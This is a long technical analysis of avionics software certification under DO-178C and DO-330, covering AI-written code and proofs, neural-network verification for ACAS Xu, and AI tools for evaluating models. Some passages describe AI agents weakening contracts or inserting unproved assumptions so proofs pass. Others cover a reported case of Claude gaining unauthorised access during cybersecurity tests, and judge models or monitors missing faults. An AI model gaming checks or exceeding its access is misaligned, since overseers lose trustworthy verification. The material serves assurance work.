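
### Smaller budgets or more software

Even a successful tool may not reduce what a manufacturer spends on software. Camus and Dion give the amount of software on three generations of Airbus aircraft:

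| Aircraft | Decade | Digital units | Software |
|---|---|---|---|
| A310 | 1970s | 77 | 4 megabytes |
| A320 | 1980s | 102 | 10 megabytes |
| A340 | 1990s | 115 | 20 megabytes |

Airbus introduced automatic code generation during this period, yet Camus and Dion say costs exploded over the same decades. If cost is proportional to volume and the tools had halved the cost per megabyte, the A340's software, five times the size of the A310's, would still have cost two and a half times as much.

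Some manufacturers probably spent their savings on new functions. Cheaper software makes it easier to justify another feature, and the Praxis and Lockheed paper mentions growing demand for functionality in a competitive market. But these figures don't show that the tools caused the growth. Airlines wanted more automation anyway, and computers had become powerful enough to provide it. The figures also don't include what Airbus spent.

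A company choosing tools should compare the cost of developing with them with the cost of developing the same functions by the old method, not with last year's budget. The software department may not shrink even if every estimate in the business case is correct.

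## Using AI to write certified code, tests and proofs

Many companies still test by hand because few of their engineers can write contracts and proofs. Large language models can now write both, as well as ordinary code and tests. An avionics company's savings from using them depend on how much of their output people still have to check.

### When a language model needs qualification

DO-330 has no separate rules for AI, so the applicant starts with the usual question of whether anyone verifies the tool's output. On a level A project, the answers look like this:

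| What the model does | Who checks the result | Qualification |
|---|---|---|
| Writes source code | People review and test it as usual | None |
| Writes source code | A proof tool compares it with its contracts, and people do the remaining checks | None for the model, TQL-4 or TQL-5 for the proof tool |
| Writes source code | Nobody reviews it against the design | TQL-1 |
| Turns test cases into test scripts | Nobody reviews the scripts | TQL-5 |
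| Reviews code instead of a person | Nobody repeats the review | TQL-5, or TQL-4 if the applicant also drops tests |

The row on test scripts follows an example from Pothon, who had a conventional program in mind.

European regulators reason the same way. In a paper for a September 2026 conference of aviation authorities, EASA (2026) wrote that an AI tool may not need qualification if its outputs are "fully and independently verified". An organisation that relies on the outputs without such a check should qualify the tool to a level that matches the risk. A reviewer who skims a thousand generated lines in an hour and approves them has not fully verified them and is in practice relying on the model.

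The first row is the easiest place to start, but it saves only the cost of writing. The team still pays for every review and test, and may pay more if the model produces code faster than people can read it.

### Why TQL-1 is out of reach

Seres (2025), in *Safety-Critical Software Process Assurance using LLMs*, calls qualification under DO-330 "currently not feasible for LLMs". He has little reason to exaggerate the obstacle, since he works for Astra Labs, which sells AI tools for certification work. He doesn't distinguish between tool qualification levels, but the difficulty is clearest at TQL-1.

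The maker of a TQL-1 tool must write requirements for everything the tool does. A conventional code generator accepts a fixed list of blocks, so its maker can specify each one. A language model accepts any text, and its maker trains it on examples instead of specifying its functions. Even if a company used the model only for one task, such as writing C for hardware drivers, the maker would still have to identify and analyse all its other functions, and nobody has a complete list of them.

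A language model's design isn't traceable either. An engineer can find the part of a conventional generator that handles absolute values and trace it to a requirement. A language model's output depends on billions of numbers set automatically during training, and no one can point to the ones that implement a given requirement. An auditor would learn almost nothing from structural coverage, because the software that runs the model performs much the same multiplications and additions for every request, and a few requests might execute nearly all of it.

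Repeatability is another problem, because models usually choose each piece of text partly at random, so the same request can produce two different programs. *On Integrating Large Language Models and Scenario-Based Programming for Improving Software Reliability* (2025) describes the models as inherently probabilistic and their output as difficult to constrain formally. A company can remove most of the variation by switching off the random choice and keeping a fixed copy of the model on fixed hardware. But rewording a request without changing its meaning might still change the code, so success on a thousand test requests is weak evidence that the next one will succeed.

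TQL-5 is harder to rule out, because it doesn't require anyone to examine the tool's internals. A fixed copy of a model could conceivably pass the user's tests for a narrow task. The applicant would still have to persuade the authority that those tests are representative, which is much harder for a model than for a program that counts executed lines.

### What authorities and standards bodies have published

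Most official publications from 2025 and 2026 concern AI that operates in aviation or AI that the agencies' own staff use. EASA's November 2025 regulatory proposal covers systems that learn from data and leaves generative AI for later, according to Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA's first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation*. In June 2026, EASA released a draft concept paper that adds further AI techniques and more highly automated operations (EASA, 2026). The September conference paper's short passage on tools is therefore unusually relevant to a software team, though it is not binding.

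In the United States, the FAA's *Use of Generative AI Tools and Services* (2025) applied only to the agency's employees and contractors, and it expired in March 2026. A July 2026 policy from the FAA's parent department (DOT, 2026) also covers only the department's own personnel. Daleo (2026) reports in *Bedford* that the FAA's administrator has since said the agency is considering AI for certification projects, but this concerns the agency's work, not the applicant's.

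*BWB and AI* (2026), an article by the consultancy JDA Solutions about an aircraft designed with AI, says that no FAA rule or advisory circular covers such designs. JDA expects the FAA to treat the AI's output as design data that must meet the existing requirements. Software would then have to satisfy the same DO-178C objectives whether a person or an AI wrote it.

The standards bodies have been working on subjects other than AI. In July 2026, RTCA's *Forum for Aeronautical Software* listed 26 public papers on DO-178C and its companion documents. Fourteen applied to DO-330, and none had AI in its title. RTCA's software committee is working on supplements about commercial off-the-shelf software, open-source software and service history, according to RTCA's *SC-240, Aviation Software Standards*. The committee's joint report with EUROCAE, *Report on plans for deliverables and future work* (2025),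 identifies documents in the DO-178C suite to update.

ISO 22440, a draft standard from outside aviation, has an appendix on classifying and qualifying AI tools, according to workshop slides from ELISA (2026), a project on Linux in safety-critical systems. An aviation applicant might borrow arguments from it but couldn't expect certification credit for following it.

Tool makers have moved faster, often by combining AI with a checker. In November 2026 AdaCore promoted GNAT Foundry, which pairs AI-written code with SPARK proof, under the headline "No One Should Trust AI to Write Their Code". The company is also working with Carnegie Mellon University researchers on Verus, a proof tool for the Rust language (Barker, 2026, *AdaCore and CMU Researchers Announce Collaboration around Formal Verification of Rust*).

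### Why proof suits an untrusted author

Seres warns that models can be very good at convincing users that a wrong answer is right. A proof checker accepts or rejects each step by fixed rules, so a persuasive explanation that may sway a human reviewer has no effect on it.

Loop invariants are a good example. *ESBMC* lists them among the things language models already write for its verification tool, and at Airbus they were the main manual step in unit proof. Take the loop that sets the first *n* entries of a table to zero, and suppose a model proposes three invariants in turn:

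| Proposed invariant | Result |
|---|---|
| *i* lies between 0 and *n* − 1, and all entries before *i* are zero | Fails, because *i* = *n* after the last pass |
| *i* lies between 0 and *n* | True, but the tool can't conclude from it that the entries are zero, so the proof of the contract fails |
| *i* lies between 0 and *n*, and all entries before *i* are zero | The proof succeeds |

Bad proposals waste only computing time, so the model can keep trying until one works, and nobody needs to know how many attempts it took.

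The checker also doesn't have to become more complicated as proofs get longer. Lean, a proof assistant, has a small core program that checks every step. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. He found it with the company's model Claude, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). The Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof the day after its release, following several independent checks. It had 17 million lines of Lean, according to their *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), and would take a person more than six months to read at one line per second without a break.

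That settles whether a checker can cope with the volume of proof an avionics project might produce, but not whether the project would prove the right things. The Riemann hypothesis is a short statement that mathematicians have studied for generations, so experts can readily confirm that the Lean version means the same thing. An avionics project may need thousands of contracts, each describing a function that nobody outside the team has seen.

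### What AI has verified so far

The largest results on real software come from security. In October 2026 Anthropic and the formal methods company Theorem used Claude to prove security properties of 123 open-source libraries. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that the work also found bugs that had gone undetected for years. *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026) reports that the proofs run to 180 million lines, or about 1.5 million per library.

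Google DeepMind followed in November with AlphaProof Code, a system of AI agents that proved security properties of the encryption code in the messaging app Signal. DeepMind has published the proofs, according to Newzroom dot Africa's *AI agents produced machine-checked proofs* (2026). AI Founders' *DeepMind's Agents Wrote 6.5 Million Lines of Proof for Signal* (2026) reports that the work took four weeks and that people wrote 26,000 lines, compared with the agents' 6.5 million, a ratio of 1 to 250.

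Both projects proved properties of compiled code. This is interesting for avionics because it avoids having to show that the compiler preserved properties proved about the source. However, the proof depends on an accurate mathematical description of the processor's instructions, which the applicant would have to justify. Security properties also cover only part of what a program should do. For example, a function that always reports a data transfer as complete, even when it isn't, could still be secure.

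*A benchmark for vericoding*, by Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (September 2025), tested whether models could write code from a formal specification and prove it correct. The models succeeded on 82% of the tasks in Dafny, a language with largely automatic proof, 44% in Verus and 27% in Lean. The tasks differed between languages, so the figures are a poor guide to which language to choose. Benchmark results also date quickly, and the Lean figure predates the results above.

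Two smaller experiments are closer to everyday avionics work. AdaCore asked an AI agent to translate part of OpenUxAS, an open-source system for unmanned aircraft, from C++ into SPARK and prove it. The translation worked, but the proof did not get very far. OpenUxAS has neither rigorous requirements nor comprehensive tests. In the other experiment, an agent repaired the proofs of existing SPARK code in about an hour with a few hints, according to Embedded Computing Design's *Developing Formally Proven Code with AI*. That code already contained detailed specifications and many of the intermediate steps of the proofs. The tasks were too different for a fair comparison, but they suggest that a company whose code already has good SPARK contracts will get much more out of these tools than one starting from old C++.

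### What is left to pay for

Suppose that writing code and proofs costs nothing. The table divides a hypothetical project of hand-written code into 100 units of cost. Only the 70% for verification comes from Airbus, and the rest of the split is an assumption:

| Activity | Conventional project | With free code and proofs |
|---|---|---|
| Writing requirements | 10 | 10 |
| Writing the design, including contracts | 12 | 12 |
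| Writing code | 8 | 0 |
| Reviewing requirements and design | 15 | 20 |
| Reviewing code, unit tests and coverage | 35 | 3 |
| Integration tests and tests on the target | 20 | 20 |
| Total | 100 | 65 |

Reviews of requirements and design become more expensive because the contracts need closer reading. The 3 units are the cost of checking the assumptions behind the proofs and looking for code that doesn't trace to any requirement. Computing and the qualification of the proof checker would cost extra.

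Much of the 35% saving was available without AI. If conventional unit proof halves the cost of design and unit verification, as Airbus forecast, it saves 23.5 units. AI saves another 11.5, 8 of them by writing the code. Proof writing was not the main expense at Airbus, where few functions needed an engineer to complete a proof by hand. On the SHOLIS project, eliminating proof writing could have saved at most 7% of the effort.

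A company without specialists has more to gain, because it may be unable to use unit proof at all today. An AI that writes invariants and repairs failed proofs could give it most of the 35 units. Reducing the work of proof also makes it reasonable to attempt properties that were too laborious before, such as those of linked lists or of several functions working together. When a requirement changes, the AI can redo the proofs overnight.

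Writing and reviewing requirements and contracts accounts for nearly two-thirds of the 65 units of cost that remain. At 100 lines a day, a careful reviewer would need 260 working days, more than a person-year, to get through the Signal project's 26,000 lines. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) also says that the bottleneck has moved to specification and modelling. Tolmach and Klaus work for a company that sells verification services, but these figures support their claim.

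*Enabling Digital Transformation in Aerospace* (2026) presents a framework in which specially trained language models also write the requirements, with textual high-level requirements and model-based low-level ones under DO-331. This could save typing, but people would have to review the high-level requirements very carefully, because every later test and proof depends on them.

### Contracts that are too weak

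A bad loop invariant makes a proof fail, but a weak contract makes it succeed too easily. For the driver function that reports whether a transfer is busy, has failed or is complete, a model might write this contract:

```
always: return BUSY, ERROR or OK
```

The correct code satisfies it, but so do the faulty code that checks the two bits in the wrong order and a function that always returns OK.

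A team can catch this by using the prover to check that the contract allows only one result for each input. If *C*(*x*, *y*) means "the contract accepts result *y* for input *x*", the prover must show that *C*(*x*, *y*₁) and *C*(*x*, *y*₂) together imply *y*₁ = *y*₂. Here the proof fails because the contract accepts both BUSY and OK for the same input. This check doesn't suit functions with several acceptable results, but for those the team can insert deliberate errors into the code and repeat the proof. If the altered code still passes, either the change made no difference or the contract is too weak. When each proof takes little effort, a team can run thousands of these trials.

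An AI agent told to make a proof succeed can also weaken the claim in less obvious ways. It might add a precondition that the busy and error bits are never both on, which would make the faulty code provable. SPARK also has a statement that tells the prover to assume something without proof. The agent therefore shouldn't have permission to change contracts, assumptions or the checker's settings, and somebody should review a complete list of the assumptions. AI Founders similarly says of Signal that the agents' work is trustworthy only because they can't edit the checker.

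### When the same model writes both sides

Generated tests have a related problem, because they can take their expected results from the code they are meant to check. Seres gives the example of a test for a function that converts a sensor reading into a temperature. The test calls the function to get the expected temperature, calls it again and compares the two, so it can never fail. A reviewer would probably notice that, but it is harder to notice when the model reads the code, works out what it returns and writes that value into the test. For the faulty driver, such a test would expect ERROR when both bits are on, and it would pass.

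DO-178C already says that tests must come from the requirements, so the simplest remedy is to withhold the code from the model. Researchers don't always take this precaution with formal properties. In *Supporting Software Formal Verification with Large Language Models* (2025), the models received both the written requirements and the C code for a set of Lockheed Martin control problems, and the ESBMC tool did the checking. Seeing the code may help a model get the variable names right, but the model could also copy a mistake from the code into the property.

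Hiding the code from the model that writes the contract isn't enough if the same model wrote the code from the same requirement. Suppose the requirement doesn't say what to report when both bits are on. A model that favours ERROR may choose it in both the code and the contract, and the proof will succeed. DO-178C's independence requirement was written with people in mind, and it would be hard to argue that two sessions with one model count as two people. Models from different companies are a better choice, though they may have learned the same habits from similar training data.

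Seres recommends using separate models for separate tasks, giving each one carefully selected project data, and recording everything AI has written and whether anyone has reviewed it. Without such records, a company can't tell where it has lost independence.

Because proof takes little effort, the team can also ask two different models to write a contract from the same requirement, then use the prover to look for an input on which the contracts disagree. If one contract gives priority to BUSY and the other to ERROR, the prover returns the case with both bits on, and an engineer can ask the system team what should happen. Agreement is less informative, since both models may have misread the requirement in the same way. An engineer who hasn't seen the code should still approve the contract before anyone tries to prove the code against it, and people should write at least some of the high-level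 tests themselves.

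## Assuring neural networks that do one fixed task

A language model that writes code stays on the ground, and engineers can check its output before the aircraft flies. Some manufacturers also want neural networks inside the aircraft, for tasks such as interpreting camera images or estimating when a part will wear out. A neural network is a long calculation whose result depends on numbers called weights, which training software adjusts until the network's outputs match a large set of examples.

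The networks closest to certification do one task and stop learning before installation, but they still complicate all three ways of saving money. A generator can turn the network into code, but no engineer designed the network, so reviewers can't check the reasoning behind it. Proof needs a precise requirement, and companies often train a network because they can't write a precise requirement for the task.

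### Where the DO-178C chain breaks

ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, is a convenient example because researchers have tested verification tools on an experimental neural version of it for years. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes the neural version's 45 networks. Each has 300 neurons in six layers, with about 13,000 weights. It takes five inputs about the two aircraft and calculates a score for each of five possible advisories, and the system issues the advisory with the lowest score.

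With a trained network, the usual links from one level of requirements to the next "are broken", according to the FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (July 2024). The designer can't derive requirements that describe the network's calculation, or show that such requirements cover the higher-level ones. The training examples take the place of low-level requirements. Reviewers can check whether the examples are correct and represent the conditions the aircraft will meet, but they can't trace any single weight to any of the examples.

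Structural coverage reveals as little about such a network as it does about a language model. The code is little more than this:

```
for each layer
    for each neuron
        sum := constant
        for each input:  sum := sum + weight * input
        if sum > 0 then output := sum else output := 0
```

One test executes every line of the network's code, and it also achieves full MC/DC if some sums are positive and others aren't. But the network's behaviour depends on which neurons are positive at the same time, and 300 neurons allow up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations, a 91-digit number.

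Coverage analysis can't find unintended functions either. If every training photograph of an occupied runway happened to contain a shadow, the network might learn to look for shadows, and no branch in the code would correspond to this mistake. EASA writes that a model's behaviour "cannot be separated from the data and learning process" behind it.

### The standards still in preparation

SAE International, which publishes the standard for aircraft systems, has worked with EUROCAE since 2019 on guidance for learned components. The American edition will be ARP6983 and the European one ED-324. *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), their presentation of the seventh draft, introduces the "machine learning constituent", one or more models together with the data processing they need. The new standard covers the data and training, while existing standards still apply to conventional software and to the system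 around the constituent.

The first edition will cover only networks that learn from labelled examples and stay fixed afterwards. It will also go no higher than software level C, so an applicant can't use it if the safety assessment calls for level A or B. The level C limit excludes the software on which conventional tools save the most, because that software needs the most verification.

The first SAE ballot produced about 1,800 comments, and the committee then aimed to publish in June 2026. In autumn 2026, EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still listed ED-324 as a draft, with a target of 31 December. The accompanying use cases should follow in mid-2027.

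The authorities' own documents are also provisional:

| Document | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| EASA's rule proposal on trustworthy AI | Published in November 2025, not yet binding |
| EASA's proposal to apply those rules to each area of aviation | Planned for 2026 |
| EASA's concept paper, third issue | Draft, with comments closed on 12 August 2026 |
| FAA's roadmap | First version, with no date for an advisory circular |

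Bailey (2025) reported in *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* that EASA planned a second rule proposal. EASA's September 2026 summary of its recent work mentions only the first.

The FAA expects its existing regulations to be adequate for fixed networks, because they require a system to perform its intended function without unacceptable hazards, no matter how the company built it. The agency considers the existing software guidance inadequate, so for now it agrees on criteria with each applicant and encourages companies to start with low-risk functions. In 2024 it thought agreed methods for highly critical networks might be possible between 2027 and 2029.

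None of these bodies appears to have published rules that let a proof about a network replace tests, as DO-333 does for conventional code. EASA and Collins Aerospace's *IPC Project ForMuLA* concluded that formal methods can help meet some objectives in EASA's guidance, including those on robustness and intended behaviour. But *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) points out that regulators haven't said which tools and methods developers should use. The FAA's roadmap treats formal methods as a research subject. An applicant who wants credit for a proof would therefore have to negotiate it, much as Airbus did under DO-178B.

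The FAA supports applying DO-330 and DO-331 to AI, and possibly extending them, but hasn't set out specific credit for a qualified training or deployment tool. Under the ordinary rules, training software would need TQL-3 at level C if nobody verified the trained network. Qualifying the software would save little, because the team would still have to verify the network. A tool can follow its training algorithm perfectly and still produce a dangerous network from bad examples.

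### One property of ACAS Xu

Researchers wrote ten properties for the ACAS Xu networks in the 2017 paper that introduced Reluplex, an early solver for neural networks. One of them concerns another aircraft that is close, straight ahead and flying towards the aircraft that carries the system. The input region is:

| Input | Range |
|---|---|
| Distance between the aircraft | 1,500 to 1,800 feet |
| Direction of the other aircraft | Within 0.06 radians (3.4°) of straight ahead |
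| Its heading relative to ours | At least 3.10 radians (178°), so almost opposite |
| Our speed | At least 980 feet per second |
| Its speed | At least 960 feet per second |

The output condition is that "clear of conflict" must not have the lowest score. If *R* is the input region, *y*₀ is the score for "clear of conflict" and *y*₁ to *y*₄ are the scores for the four turns, then for every input in *R*:

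*y*₀ > min(*y*₁, *y*₂, *y*₃, *y*₄)

The solver searches for a counterexample, an input in *R* for which *y*₀ is less than or equal to each of the other four scores. If it finds one, engineers can run the network on that input and see the wrong advice. Showing that none exists proves the property for every input in *R*.

A tiny network shows how the search works. It has one input *x* between −1 and 1, and two neurons:

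- *a* = max(0, *x*)
- *b* = max(0, −*x*)
- output = *a* + *b*

Suppose the output must never exceed 1.5. The solver first calculates that *a* and *b* each lie between 0 and 1. From these ranges alone, the output might be as high as 2, so the proof fails. The solver then splits the problem according to whether *x* is positive. If it is, *b* is zero, and if it isn't, *a* is zero. The output is at most 1 in both cases, which proves the property.

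With 300 neurons, the solver can't check every combination of positive and zero outputs. It can often use the limits on the inputs to establish that a neuron is always positive or always zero, and it checks both cases for the other neurons only when necessary. The best tools also track how the neurons depend on the inputs instead of treating each neuron's range separately, which gives tighter limits and leaves fewer cases to check.

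### What the solvers can handle

At the 2026 competition, the winning tool, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, or 94%. Solving a problem means either proving the property or finding a counterexample. Ladner and colleagues give results for each set of problems, including these:

| Task of the networks | Weights and other parameters | Solved by the winning tool |
|---|---|---|
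| Collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 186 of 186 |
| Predicting the remaining life of aircraft parts | 60,000 to 262,000 | 62 of 62 |
| Recognising objects in photographs (VGG-16) | 138 million | 18 of 18 |
| Recognising traffic signs | 0.9 to 1.7 million | 36 of 45, all counterexamples |
| Classifying small images, with problems chosen partly for difficulty | Not stated | 38 of 60 |

Some of the ACAS Xu problems originally took days to solve. Three tools now solve the full set within a limit of about two minutes per problem, proving 139 and finding counterexamples for 47. The other results show that difficulty depends on how much the inputs can vary and how the developers trained the network, as well as on the network's size.

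The 94% isn't a forecast for a new project, because the participants voted on which problems to include in the main track and could tune their tools. DO-333 also requires soundness, but eight of the 13 tools gave at least one wrong answer or failed to supply a valid counterexample, and the winner did so once. Many of the methods also assume exact arithmetic, while the aircraft's computer rounds its results. *A Review of Formal Methods applied to Machine Learning* (Urban and Miné, 2021) identifies soundness, including for rounded arithmetic, as a property avionics developers need from formal tools.

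At level C, a network verifier would need only TQL-5, even if the applicant used its results to drop other activities. That keeps qualification cheap, but the applicant would still need a good argument for soundness. A separate program that checks the verifier's proofs could help, and the competition's organisers eventually want every claimed proof to come with evidence that such a program can check. Such evidence would be particularly useful for Vibecheck, the runner-up, which its developers built in two months with Anthropic's Claude Code. Vibecheck solved 3,108 problems without a recorded error, but an authority would have little reason to trust its code.

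### Why robustness is not safety

Many of the image problems concern local robustness. Given a test image *x* and a small number *ε*, the solver tries to prove that the network gives the same answer for every image whose pixels each differ from those of *x* by at most *ε*. A proof rules out some surprising failures, but only for images very close to the chosen test image.

In one set of 100 problems, tools must determine whether a network still recognises an object when the camera moves by about a hundredth of a millimetre. The best tools solved 99 of them. But an aircraft's camera will capture fog, glare and unfamiliar airports, and those images aren't within *ε* of a clear test photograph. Nobody knows how to describe "all images of a runway" as a range for each pixel.

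A network can also be robust and wrong, because a proof of robustness shows only that its answer stays the same when the input is disturbed. In the competition's data, one network trained for robustness classified only 57% of undisturbed images correctly, and was both correct and provably robust for 35%.

The ACAS Xu property is more meaningful, since it covers a physical situation instead of the inputs near one example. But at the speeds it specifies, the aircraft approach each other at more than 1,900 feet per second, so they could collide in less than a second. A network could satisfy the property and still give its first warning far too late. The other nine properties cover more situations, but together they don't define good collision avoidance the way a complete contract defines a C function.

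Proof is more useful when engineers have an independent definition of the right answer. The FAA gives the example of a network that approximates equations too slow to solve in flight. Similarly, the ACAS Xu networks approximate a large table of scores, so engineers can compare their outputs with the table. Networks that predict the remaining life of a part are another reasonable place to start. They have no complete specification, but engineers can check that signs of greater wear never increase the predicted life.

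### Where conventional tools still save money

After training, the network is a fixed mathematical function, and the FAA describes its implementation as "entirely traditional". A qualified generator could turn the function into C, a compiler proved correct could translate the C, and an analysis tool could calculate the maximum running time. These tools suit the network because its code consists of simple operations in loops of fixed length.

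However, the code is so short that a generator wouldn't save much programming or code review. Copying errors are most likely in the weights, and the 45 ACAS Xu networks together have almost 600,000 of them. A company could leave its conversion program unqualified and use a simple checker, qualified to TQL-5, to compare every number in the aircraft's software with the trained network. Large networks that need specialised chips would be harder to assure, because their code is more complicated and the chip may round or reorder the arithmetic.

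A monitor offers a larger potential saving. This is a conventional program that checks the network's output and overrides it if necessary. For the ACAS Xu property, it could be:

```
advisory := the advisory with the lowest score
if intruder_close_and_head_on and advisory = CLEAR
    then advisory := the turn with the lowest score
```

Unit proof can show that this code never reports "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is in the dangerous region. The proof holds whatever numbers the network gives as its five scores, so the company can retrain the network without repeating the proof. If the authority accepts that the monitor prevents the most serious failures, the safety assessment might assign the network a lower software level. That could bring a network within the scope of ARP6983 even when the function as a whole is at level A or B.

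### Is a monitor enough?

Supporters of this approach can argue that passengers don't need every weight in the network explained, as long as the aircraft is safe. If a small, proved program blocks all the dangerous outputs, the network's mistakes only reduce performance. The company then pays to rigorously verify a few dozen lines of code instead of trying to verify a network that nobody fully understands.

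The argument depends on the monitor being able to identify dangerous outputs. The monitor described above prevents a false "clear of conflict", but it may choose a turn towards the other aircraft because it still uses the network's scores to choose. It also needs the other aircraft's position from a reliable sensor. If a network finds the runway in a camera image and no other instrument can confirm the position, the monitor cannot check it.

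The FAA's roadmap raises three doubts: whether engineers designed the monitor's model of safe behaviour correctly, how confident they can be in the backup system, and why a backup that guarantees safety isn't the main system. There is a good reason not to make it the main system if it is safe but less useful. For example, a taxiing aircraft can stop when its guidance network fails, but it needs to keep moving in normal operation. An aircraft about to land has no equally simple option.

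False alarms can also make a safe design impractical. If a monitor wrongly rejects one output in a thousand and the network produces an output every second, the backup takes over about every 17 minutes. Engineers can loosen the monitor's limits, but it may then miss real errors.

*Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), the final report of a three-year US project, examined monitoring during flight and still recommended new standards and certification processes specific to AI. That seems right for networks that interpret images, because the monitor usually has no independent way to check their output. For a network that only advises or controls within limits engineers can measure, a proved monitor with a safe fallback may well be enough, using methods that authorities already accept.

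## Automating the evaluation of general-purpose AI models

A collision-avoidance network takes five inputs and chooses among five advisories, while a general-purpose model such as Claude accepts any text and can write code, give medical advice or operate a computer. Nobody can list everything such a model should do, so developers evaluate it mostly by putting it in many situations and judging how it behaves. People used to write the situations and read the results. Other AI models now do much of this work, and they produce far more situations and results than anyone could check.

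### How the tools work

Petri, an open-source tool that Anthropic released in October 2025, uses one model to audit another. A researcher writes a short instruction describing a situation, for example one in which the tested model comes across private information that could clear somebody of an accusation. An auditor model turns this into a conversation, in which it plays the user and invents the results of any tools the tested model calls. A judge model then reads the transcript and scores it for behaviors such as deceiving the user.

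Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) describes a round of tests with 181 of these instructions. Two auditor models ran each instruction, producing 362 transcripts per tested model. Three judges from different companies scored each transcript, giving 1,086 scores per tested model. Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs*, reports that Anthropic has used Petri on every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5 and passed its development to an independent nonprofit in May 2026.

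Petri searches broadly for problems, while Bloom, another open-source tool, measures how often one chosen behaviour occurs. Bloom works in four steps (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025). A model analyses a description of the behaviour, generates scenarios likely to bring it out, and runs them on the model being tested. A judge then scores each transcript from 1 to 10. The main result is the share of transcripts that score at least 7.

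Other tools work before or after such audits. Screening tools check training data and reject harmful examples. Monitors check an AI agent's actions and written reasoning while it works. Using one frontier model (one of the most capable available) to monitor another is now typical, according to *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) from the AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a British government research organisation. Public trackers, such as one from the security startup Gray Swan, let outsiders compare models' results on the same safety tests.

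### What they save

Few figures exist on the effort involved. Anthropic says Petri lets a researcher test an idea about a model's behaviour with "only minutes of hands-on effort". Gupta and colleagues needed only a few days to design and generate four benchmarks and apply them to 16 models. Neither source gives a comparable figure for doing the work by hand. If a person took 15 minutes to read and score each transcript, the 362 transcripts for one model would take about 90 hours, or more than two working weeks.

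At a larger scale, automated review is the only realistic option. In 2026 Anthropic searched its records for cases in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a scan of 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, after which Claude reviewed the 9.2 million flagged transcripts. At a minute each, that review would take one person about 85 years of full-time work.

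### DO-330's questions

DO-330 doesn't apply to any of these tools, but its questions do. The table shows which of its three criteria would fit each tool best:

| Tool | Work it replaces | What happens if it misses an error | Closest criterion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated audit | Writing scenarios and reading transcripts | The developer releases a model with an unnoticed fault | 3, or 2 if a clean result justifies dropping other tests |
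| Training-data screen | Reading the data | The model learns from harmful examples | 3, or 2 on the same condition |
| Monitor that reads records afterwards | Reading the records | Nobody investigates an incident | 3, or 2 on the same condition |
| Grader whose scores train a model | Rating the model's answers | The model learns the grader's mistakes | 1 |

The same judge model can therefore appear in two rows. When a developer uses it only to measure a finished model, its mistakes don't change that model. Aviation standards would require much stricter qualification if the developer also used its scores as rewards in training, because its mistakes would then affect the product itself. A monitor that blocks an agent's actions during use would count as part of the operating software, like the proved monitor for a collision-avoidance network, so the ordinary software objectives would apply to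 it.

Anthropic's first scan covered about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents but missed a fourth. The company had used an AI agent to find the relevant transcripts, and the agent overlooked a set in which Claude also had internet access. Staff discovered that set in August while collecting transcripts to share with METR, a nonprofit that assesses risks from AI. Judging each transcript more accurately wouldn't have caught the fourth incident, because it was in the set that was never scanned.

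The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that some of Anthropic's safety filters did not run on contractors' conversations for eleven months. A qualification test of the filters would not have revealed this gap. In an avionics project, the applicant has to show which objective each tool's result supports and for which software, so somebody at least has to write down what the tool covers.

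So far, most of the evidence that the tools don't miss errors comes from their makers. Gupta and colleagues tested Bloom on ten models instructed to behave oddly, and it told nine of them apart from the normal versions. The tenth was hardly a miss, because the normal model promoted itself as much as the one instructed to. The team also scored 40 transcripts by hand and compared their scores with those of 11 judge models. Claude Opus 4.1 matched the human scores best, with a correlation of 0.86, where 1 would mean that it ranked the transcripts in the same order.

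That is respectable, but a correlation isn't a miss rate. A judge could rank 39 transcripts perfectly and overlook the one that matters.

### What qualifying a grader would involve

TQL-5 is the only level that a grader built on a language model could conceivably reach. The grader's qualification file might contain:

- the operational requirements, which name the behaviours it must detect, the longest transcript it must handle and the score that counts as a detection
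- transcripts with known answers that the grader's developers have never seen
- the measured miss rate for each behaviour, and the rate of false alarms
- the exact version of the model, its instructions and its settings
- the changes after which somebody must repeat the tests

The last two items matter more than they would for a coverage analyser. In the Bloom experiments, Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached a correlation of 0.75 and Opus 4.1 reached 0.86 on the same transcripts. GPT-5 often gave different scores when it judged the same transcript several times. In one case, replacing the model that plays the scenarios had an even larger effect, shrinking the gap between an oddly behaving model and a normal one from about six points to one. A company that moved to a newer model for either job would have a different tool, and the old miss rate would no longer apply.

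UK AISI built a monitor to detect models that cheat in its tests, then estimated how often it missed cheating, using examples that people had found. Because the monitor may miss some cases, UK AISI treats the monitor's counts as lower bounds.

### How many planted faults are enough?

Suppose a company wants to claim that its grader misses fewer than 10% of transcripts with a certain fault, such as a model lying about work it hasn't done. The company plants the fault in *n* transcripts and the grader finds all of them. If the true miss rate were 10%, the chance of such a perfect result would be 0.9ⁿ. To claim 95% confidence, the company needs that chance to be no more than 5%:

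0.9ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so *n* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.9 ≈ 28.4

It therefore needs 29 planted faults and no misses. Each miss raises the number:

| Planted faults | Missed | Miss rate the company can claim, with 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | Below 26% |
| 29 | 0 | Below 10% |
| 46 | 1 | Below 10% |
| 61 | 2 | Below 10% |
| 50 | 5 | Below 20% |
| 299 | 0 | Below 1% |

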